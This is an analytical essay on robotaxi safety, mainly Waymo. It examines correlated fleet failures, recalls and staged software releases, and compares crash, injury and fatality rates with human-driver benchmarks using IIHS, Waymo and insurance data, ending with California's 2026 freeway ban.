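Supporters of automated vehicles can reply that identical software is also an advantage. An examiner's half-hour driving test assesses only one learner, while a tester who finds that a software version can't handle roundabouts has learned something about every car that runs it. Running Mcity's 783 test cases for each human learner would be far too expensive, but a fleet of 4,000 cars with the same software needs them run only once, which is about one case for every five cars.

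This is true, but it weakens the licensing argument, because a regulator with only one version to examine can't claim that the test has to be short. Any blind spot the testers miss will also be in every car that runs that version.

A better reply to the worry about correlated failure is that a whole fleet can be corrected at once. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 driverless vehicles the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. No licensing authority can do this with human drivers. When one teenager drives into floodwater, others can learn from it only if they hear about it, and many will ignore the warning. However, Waymo's restrictions only avoided the problem,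 and the company was still working on a final remedy in early May.

New software can take weeks to reach every car and can bring new flaws. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a change in how Waymo's software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The flaw arrived in a release dated 20 August 2025 and reached 3,067 vehicles through the same update channel that later delivered the correction. The first known case was on 22 September, and the last car received the correction eight weeks later, on 17 November. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations over this behaviour, but it caused no collisions.

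Even so, repair can lower the average risk. In the mattress example, people and software both start with an expected 0.4 dangerous encounters a year. The human figure comes from four drivers who each meet a mattress once in ten years, and the software figure comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance of 400 encounters. If the developer notices the first encounter and corrects every car within eight weeks, there are about 60 encounters instead of 400, and the expected number falls to 0.06. Nobody corrects the four human drivers, although they may learn from a narrow escape.

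The calculation depends on the developer noticing the failure. A car that hits a mattress leaves evidence, but one that only follows it too closely may leave none, in which case the eight-week period doesn't begin.

### How people fail together

Human failures are not independent either. Ice can affect thousands of drivers on the same morning. In February 2021, more than 130 vehicles crashed on one icy stretch of freeway in Fort Worth, Texas, and six people died. On holidays, more drivers than usual are tired or have been drinking. So the standard deviation of 2 is too low for people if it is meant to describe how many fail on a given day.

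Human drivers can also share a hidden flaw. Driving instructors used to teach learners to pump the brakes on a slippery road. This was sound advice until cars had anti-lock brakes, which work best under steady pressure. Millions of drivers then had the same wrong habit, and no one could correct it remotely, as a manufacturer can with a fleet's software.

People usually react to a shared danger in different ways. On an icy morning some stay home, some drive slowly and some drive too fast, and the cautious ones can sometimes warn or block the rest. In San Francisco the human drivers faced the same dead traffic lights as the robotaxis. Many no doubt drove badly, but none had to wait for permission from an overloaded office.

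Holidays can also disrupt a fleet. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco over the Fourth of July and blocked traffic, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A human driver can run out of charge in a traffic jam too, but many cars in a fleet can run low at once if the same company decides when they all charge.

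### When equal averages are not equally safe

There is a good case for comparing policies only by their expected number of deaths. A death is as bad in a year with many deaths as in a year with few. Someone who prefers the steadier of two policies with the same expected deaths seems to care more about the statistics than about the people. Someone who accepts a higher average to avoid rare bad years in effect lets more people die for the sake of predictability.

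The argument works best for harms that grow in proportion to the number of failures. This is mostly true of crashes caused by a latent flaw and spread over weeks and cities, since hospitals can treat each victim and the hundredth crash is about as harmful as the first. The harm from stopped cars grows faster than their number, because one is a nuisance but a hundred can close the roads around a hospital. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. In such events, a fleet with the same average number of stops as human drivers would be less safe because many of its cars would stop at once.

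Some regulators go further and treat large accidents as worse than their death toll implies. A Dutch guideline for plants that handle dangerous substances allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 100 or more only once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times as rare, although being ten times as rare would be enough to keep the average number of deaths per year the same. This approach is disputed, and it would apply more naturally to a mass stoppage during a fire than to a run of separate crashes.

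Equal averages are also harder to establish for software. An authority can estimate how many drivers have a blind spot by studying a few thousand of them. For a software version, the corresponding figure is a judgement about how likely it is that one object has the flaw. If the true chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the average number of flawed cars in a fleet of 4,000 would be 40 instead of 4. Yet in 99 cases out of 100 the software would not have the flaw, and nobody would see any difference on the road. Average crash rates have the same limitation, because they mostly reflect flaws that driving conditions have already exposed.

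Equal average risk should count as equal safety when the harm is roughly proportional to the number of failures and good evidence supports the average. When failures that happen together do more harm than the same number of separate failures, a regulator needs a separate limit on how many cars can fail at once.

### Staged release and limits on fleet size

A developer can give new software to a few cars first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. The 2017 blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* compares this to how governments license new drivers and later remove those with bad records. It recommends starting with test tracks, simulation and safety drivers, then moving to carefully monitored service, and returning to supervised driving if the accident rate looks too high. It also warns that a company that disables every car whenever it finds a flaw will soon have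 no customers, so companies will usually ban only the risky roads or situations. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026.

How much a trial stage reveals depends on how often the cars meet the trigger. If m cars drive for a time t, and each meets the trigger once in a time T on average, the chance of at least one encounter is

1 − e^(−mt/T)

If 40 cars drive for two weeks, a trigger that each car meets once a month is almost certain to turn up. A mattress that each car meets once in ten years has a 14 per cent chance of turning up. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the 40 cars would need about nine months, while a fleet of 4,000 would need three days.

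Staged release is therefore a poor way to find rare flaws, but it limits the damage once someone has found one. If a repair takes eight weeks, the 40 cars will meet 0.6 more mattresses on average, and 4,000 cars will meet about 60. Staging did not reveal the school-bus flaw, because the first known case came after broad deployment, even though that took place nearly a month after the release date. Waymo then released the correction in stages too, which guards against a bad repair but leaves some cars running the flawed software for longer. The last citation dates from 14 November, nine days after the first cars received the new software.

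A cap on fleet size limits how many cars can stop at once, whatever the cause, but doesn't make any single car safer. With 1,000 cars instead of 4,000, the average number with the blind spot falls to 1 and the worst case falls to 1,000. If people drive themselves instead of taking the missing 3,000 robotaxis, the cap brings back ordinary human crashes. It also gives the developer less experience to find flaws with.

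Dividing the same number of cars among several companies can also limit the damage. Four fleets of 1,000, each with its own independently developed software, would have the same average of 4 affected cars but a standard deviation of 63, half what it was before. The benefit shrinks if the companies build on the same pretrained model or depend on the same mobile network.

After the Baidu outage in Wuhan, China in effect imposed a temporary cap on robotaxi fleets. The authorities stopped issuing new permits in April, so companies could not add cars to existing fleets or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that this was at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu. The freeze held back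 rivals whose software had not failed, which makes sense only if regulators suspected a weakness common to the industry. They completed an industry-wide safety review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. Apollo Go began returning to Wuhan in August, in outer districts where a stopped car blocks fewer people.

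San Francisco's agencies have asked California to require more of companies as their fleets grow. SFMTA wants each company to write an emergency plan suited to the number of its driverless cars, test it in exercises with the city and update it as the fleet expands, because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Waymo argues in its filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules. It says it has already added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. Those measures would probably have shortened the queue in December. They wouldn't help much if an earthquake also cut the mobile network, and the city could only find out what the cars would do then by rehearsing it with the company.

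## Comparing crash rates with human benchmarks

Crash statistics barely reflect stoppages like those in Wuhan and San Francisco, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed. They are still the best evidence on whether robotaxis hit people and things less often than human drivers do. Anyone who wants regulators to accept a good crash record in place of complete training data needs a fair comparison showing that robotaxis do.

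The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The comparison uses the number of crashes and miles driven for both automated vehicles and human drivers. The hard part is counting the same kinds of crashes and miles for both.

### How to build a fair comparison

The definition of a crash causes the most trouble. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash until the rules changed in 2025. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they leave about half of all crashes unreported.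 Comparing the raw totals would therefore penalize robotaxi companies for reporting more.

Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human total includes the miles of both cars. According to national figures cited by Waymo, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An automated fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

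The human data also has to match the roads and places where the robotaxis drive. If the robotaxis don't use freeways, researchers should remove freeway crashes and miles from the human data. The data should come from the same cities, and ideally the same districts, since people crash more often per mile in dense areas.

There are two ways to deal with the crashes that people don't report. One is to add an estimate of them to the human side. If people leave out a share u of their crashes, then

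true crashes = reported crashes / (1 − u)

A federal estimate is that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries go unreported, so 100 reported crashes represent about 147 actual ones. A comparison can raise the human crash count to correct for this, or it can remove from the robotaxi count every crash that a person would not have reported.

The last step is to allow for luck. If crashes follow a Poisson process, as needless braking does in the ISO 21448 example, then a fleet with x crashes could easily have had a few more or fewer. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from L to U, where

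P(x or more crashes | average L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer crashes | average U) = 0.025

Dividing L and U by the miles driven gives the range of crash rates that fit the data. Human drivers have so many crashes that chance hardly affects the estimate of their crash rate.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made such a comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered only 977 incidents because companies had often reported the same event several times. The researchers dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to use, which left 736.

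They then read the company's description of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. An inflated airbag always counted as a yes. If somebody complained of pain but then left the scene, the answer was probably no. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They marked 80 incidents "yes" and 79 "maybe", and counted all 159. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them.

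Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, all off freeways, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, also excluding freeways, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The Poisson interval for 64 crashes is 49.3 to 81.7, and the reported ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60 to 75 per cent.

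The researchers' judgement in coding the descriptions affects the result more than chance does. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the final sample, of which the researchers marked 25 yes, 39 maybe and 308 no. Waymo's rate would be 88 per cent below the human one if only the yes cases counted, and 83 per cent above it if all 372 did. The second comparison would be unfair, because the human data contain few of the minor scrapes marked no.

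To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to dismiss 139 wrongly. They checked their coding by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports, and found them in 68 per cent of the crashes coded "yes", 42 per cent of those coded "maybe" and 16 per cent of those coded "no". If the 16 per cent share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, adding all such crashes would bring the total to about 113, still 44 per cent below the human rate. However, the crash descriptions come from the companies, and nearly all of them have parts blacked out.

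The results differ considerably between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | about 4% higher |

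The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it rests on only 2 Waymo crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. The interval runs from 87 per cent below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

The mix of cities makes almost no difference to the overall figure, even though Phoenix has more than half of Waymo's miles and only 43 per cent of the human ones. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer.

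The comparison matches cities better than it matches road types. About 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo probably did much more of its driving on slow streets. Collisions on slow streets are less severe, but those streets have more cyclists, pedestrians and junctions, so it isn't obvious whether the difference favours Waymo or the human drivers. No one publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to find out.

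The reduction was also much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. In collisions between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers do. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40 per cent less often per mile than for human-driven cars, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but far too few to support a conclusion.

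### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published the same kind of comparison in scientific journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the results of Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million driverless miles: 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. Their peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reduction in injuries from single-vehicle crashes was also statistically significant.

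Since September 2024, Waymo has updated the comparison on a public website and let anyone download the underlying crash and mileage data. The comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77. The table below gives crash counts calculated from the published reductions. Its intervals don't account for uncertainty in the benchmark.

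| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals are narrow, but they account only for random variation, not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, and acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit every city. Without the correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole reduction.

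The larger sample also helps answer some questions that the IIHS study could not. Waymo's cars had 9 crashes in which a cyclist was hurt, where human drivers would have had 65. For pedestrians the figures are 7 and 93, and for collisions at intersections they are 15 and 404. Rear-end collisions fell by the smallest proportion, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, the other driver usually caused the impact in such collisions, and even a very good driver has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

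### Why San Francisco shows both 35 and 90 per cent

IIHS reports that driverless Waymo cars in San Francisco have 35 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Most of the gap comes from differences in which crashes each organisation counts and where it counts them.

Part of it is the difference between all crashes and crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues' own data for San Francisco show 0.31 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is about 76 per cent lower, but it is based on only five crashes.

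The figure for all crashes is so much lower probably because the police there record few minor collisions. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 53 per cent of human crash involvements in the San Francisco area were in crashes with an injury or death, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. Some of this difference reflects Arizona's lower damage threshold of $300. But Waymo's researchers have also found that California's police data systematically omit crashes with only property damage. Waymo (2025) gives this as a reason for no longer displaying police-reported crashes on its website, though they remain in the downloads. If minor crashes are missing from the human data but included in Waymo's, 35 per cent is too low. The figure is also imprecise because San Francisco had only 25 crashes, which gives an interval of 4 to 58 per cent.

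Both rates differ between the 76 and 90 per cent estimates. Waymo's website lists 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars in San Francisco, about twice the IIHS figure, because it includes every alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers left out those they thought nobody would have reported. The two sources also cover different years. But the human benchmark rises far more, from 1.27 to 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this increase, since it would raise 1.27 to about 1.9.

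Most of the rest is probably location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars in those years stayed roughly within the city itself. Waymo starts from the county's data and then weights them by where its cars drive. It divides the map into small cells and calculates

benchmark = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 1 crash per million miles in the suburbs and 9 downtown, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.6. If a robotaxi fleet does 80 per cent of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 7.4, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the robotaxis do.

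This adjustment is right in principle, because quiet suburban streets should not lower the benchmark for a car that spends its day downtown. But it requires an estimate of how far people drive in every small cell, which is harder to obtain than a county total. If the estimate for a busy cell is too low, the human crash rate there comes out too high, and Waymo's heavy use of that cell gives the error more weight in the benchmark. The benchmark also changes when the fleet starts driving in different places. In March 2026 Waymo gave it as 7.25 for San Francisco, and three months and 15 million miles later it was 6.71, perhaps because the cars had spread to places where people crash less.

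A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's higher figure for its own cars, 0.67, with the IIHS figure for human drivers, 1.27, without correcting for location or unreported crashes. Waymo's figure is still 47 per cent lower. It is hard to find a comparison in these data in which Waymo's cars injure people in San Francisco as often as human drivers do, but the exact size of the reduction is much less certain than "90 per cent" suggests.

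### Criticisms and Waymo's answers

Critics also object to the benchmarks because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, and an empty car has nobody to injure. The effect is visible in the IIHS study, where 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes in which the Waymo had passengers. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag inflated are down by 82 per cent, the same as crashes with injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

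Another objection is that the benchmark includes everyone who drives in the area. A passenger who doesn't take a robotaxi may take an Uber, so professional drivers on the same streets could be a fairer comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made that comparison for San Francisco, using mileage that companies had reported to California's regulators. Automated vehicles with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human drivers. The driverless sample was small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. Waymo answers that a comparison with professional drivers could be informative, but that no public data give the crashes and miles of taxi and ride-hail drivers for a wide range of outcomes. Whether the benchmark should include drunk and distracted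 drivers depends on what one thinks the standard should be.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add to traffic. Waymo says that they would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause more crashes overall, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold is not quite right, because the effect depends on how much human driving robotaxis replace. With an injury rate 82 per cent lower, they could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But if they replaced no human driving, for instance because their passengers would otherwise have taken the train, every extra mile would add some risk.

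The crash rates for both robotaxis and human drivers include crashes they did not cause, so counting these crashes doesn't bias the comparison. But the rates don't show how often the software was to blame. Insurance claims come closer to showing this, because people claim against a driver's liability insurance when they think that driver owes them money. Claims also avoid the gaps in police records.

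The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims, both comparing Waymo with human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo reports that over the first 3.8 million miles its cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, the reductions were 88 per cent for property damage and 92 per cent for injuries.

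The second study also tested whether Waymo's advantage comes from its newer cars, which have better brakes and automatic emergency braking. Compared only with people driving models from 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Police data, company reports and insurance claims have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence. But they are less independent than they look, because Waymo took part in the insurance studies and the IIHS researchers had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes. If Waymo overstated its miles, all these crash rates would be too low. There is no sign that it did, and it would have had to triple its mileage to produce the IIHS result.

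### Deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same method to work as quickly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In the simplest case, nobody dies at all, and the reasoning is the same as in ISO 21448's braking example. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the confidence level, the number of miles needed is

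n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the probability of driving a mile without a death (R) was 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence (C = 0.95) that automated vehicles are at least this safe, they would have to drive about 275 million miles (n) without a death.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they released their cars. The distance is now within reach, however. Waymo covered about 51 million driverless miles between April and June 2026 alone, which was possible only because it was already running a commercial service.

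The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were better.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to 275 million, but its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. No one could reasonably blame the Waymo, but the death still has to count because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while stopped.

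The national death rate is also a poor match for these counts, because it measures people killed on all kinds of road, while Waymo's figures measure vehicles involved in crashes. The IIHS data offer a closer benchmark. On city streets, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles (4,895 in 222 billion miles, counting each vehicle separately). At that rate, they would have been involved in 1.1 over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but there was a one in three chance of that even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

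At the human rate, about 6 fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo's website lists three crashes with a serious injury or death but doesn't state how many were fatal. If only one was, Waymo's fatal crash rate would be below the human rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but with two the result would narrowly miss that threshold. The count of three may rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it has obtained the police report. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a reduction in deaths, and it is right not to claim a proven one, since a single crash could change the result.

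There is indirect evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are down by 95 per cent, and many deaths on American roads involve speeding or alcohol, which the software is designed to avoid. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the company ran that test on its own simulator, and a simulation is most likely to lack the rarest failures. It would be surprising if Waymo's cars turned out to kill as many people per mile as human drivers, but the crash counts alone do not yet rule it out.

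### Companies that publish no mileage

All of this evidence is about Waymo. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox, and 10 for the remaining companies combined, but they could not calculate crash rates because these companies publish little or no mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 500,000, so the counts alone cannot be compared with human crash rates.

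Researchers can still study what kinds of crashes these companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. This can help find weaknesses by showing that a fleet has an unusually large share of one type. But shares can mislead when they are used in place of rates. If a fleet halves its rear-end collisions and eliminates all its other crashes, its share of rear-end collisions rises to 100 per cent, although it has become much safer.

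Cruise's record shows why Waymo's results can't be used to judge other companies. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes before the company took them off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The early San Francisco comparison, which used mileage from state regulators, found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Both companies operated in the same city under the same state rules, and neither had to prove that its training data was complete.

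Better data would not be hard to collect. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want NHTSA to record injuries on the scale that police use and to mark the most complete report on each crash. Reading hundreds of crash descriptions by hand took a long time and will become impractical as fleets grow. The 2025 change to the reporting rules removed many trivial incidents but made it harder to compare total crashes with human data. When damage is below $1,000, a company must now report a collision if its car hit something, but usually not if another vehicle hit its car. No human crash data follow that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its total number of crashes with the human total.

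Waymo can offer a safety record for injuries, at least for the software and roads that produced it. Other companies can't use their crash records in place of evidence about their training data until they publish their mileage, because a crash rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven.

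## What a good crash record leaves open

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering roadworks where there were people and equipment. By then Waymo had published a record of 271 million driverless miles with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That record hardly measures the danger that worried the DMV, so the order doesn't contradict it.

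Two incidents led to the order. Three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

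Waymo had already paused freeway trips in May, after its cars entered roadworks, which led to its June recall. One Bay Area passenger wrote that the car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it, according to SFist (2026). In a July report to NHTSA, Waymo said it had changed the software to recognize freeway roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down whenever the car might be among them. It had also improved its handling of planned roadworks and made more remote help available to cars that entered them anyway. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but not in the Bay Area until about the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

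Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three cars therefore drove past the cones despite the latest update. These may be the same three that the DMV cited. Potter dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but KQED's article of 17 November places it in the previous week, which fits 9 November better.

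After the order, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). The company said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents".

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One is for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of the month. The other is for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily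 obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that flaw on 6 November.

The DMV has set no timetable for lifting the ban. It first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Neither more safe miles in the city nor an inventory of Waymo's training data would provide that proof.

### Dangerous driving that leaves no crash

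It matters that nobody was hurt, but eleven incidents are too few to show that the cars were safe. Suppose each entry into closed lanes has the same chance c of ending in a collision, independently of the others. The chance of eleven entries without a collision is

(1 − c)¹¹

which stays above 5 per cent until c reaches about 24 per cent. Eleven escapes are therefore compatible with a collision in nearly one entry out of four. The true figure may be much lower, but the absence of collisions can't establish that.

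A crash rate combines how often a car does something dangerous with how often the danger ends in a crash:

crash rate = Σ hᵢcᵢ

where hᵢ is the number of dangerous acts of type i per mile and cᵢ is the chance that one of them causes a crash. Crash counts reveal only the total. The second factor also depends on other people. On Interstate 280 an officer pulled in front of the Waymo, and a road worker who hears a car coming may jump clear. A car that passes a stopped school bus does no harm unless a child happens to be crossing.

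The comparison also leaves out some crashes. To match police data, Waymo counts a crash only if its own vehicle made contact. If another driver swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit a barrier, the crash would not count. This rule is fair because police records also omit vehicles that were not touched, but it excludes harm that human and automated drivers cause without contact.

A person's clean record has the same gaps. Someone who has driven for thirty years without a crash may have sent hundreds of text messages at the wheel. People also drive badly around roadworks. About 900 people died in crashes in American work zones in 2023, most of them drivers and passengers. No one regularly counts how often human drivers enter closed lanes without hitting anything, so the DMV had no human rate to compare with Waymo's.

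This is a good reply for city streets, because most dangerous habits would cause some collisions over 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars have had few. There is much less evidence for freeways. Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeway crashes and miles, and it didn't start offering passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025.

Freeways also need a stricter benchmark than surface streets. In the 50 largest American urban areas, human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo research republished by Awan (2026). A robotaxi that matched the human surface-street rate while driving on freeways would therefore have more than twice the fatal crash rate of human drivers there.

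A good average can hide this kind of problem. Suppose 2 per cent of a fleet's miles are on freeways, where its cars injure people twice as often as human drivers do, and the same factor of 2.3 applies to injuries. If the fleet matched Waymo's published rates on its other miles, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

Researchers can check whether a good average hides a bad record in some conditions by breaking the record down, as Waymo has done by time of day. Only about 1.5 per cent of human driving takes place between midnight and 4 a.m., when the human crash rate is two to six times the average, so those hours have little effect on the overall human figure. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in every time window, and just over half of the 359 injury crashes they avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and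 4 a.m. Waymo's average evidently does not hide a bad night-time record. The same check for roadworks would require the number of roadworks the cars passed and a human crash rate at roadworks.

Police can document some dangerous acts. New California rules let them cite the company that owns a driverless car for its traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Citations would cover a car that drives through cones without touching anyone. But an officer has to be there to see the violation, so citations are better for revealing a problem than for measuring how often it happens.

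### When the software changes

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. The technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from those miles.

How much this matters depends on the kind of crash. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every six weeks. At its pace in the spring of 2026, each version would drive about 24 million miles. It would have about 16 injury crashes at the fleet's usual rate, compared with about 90 at the human rate. If a version had become as dangerous as the average human driver, the increase in injury crashes would be noticeable within a week or two.

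Twenty-four million miles is too little driving to show reliably whether a version has fewer fatal crashes than people do. A version that matched the human rate for city streets would average about half a fatal crash over that distance and have a 59 per cent chance of none. It could run for its full six weeks and be replaced by the next before anyone noticed that it was no better than people at avoiding fatal crashes.

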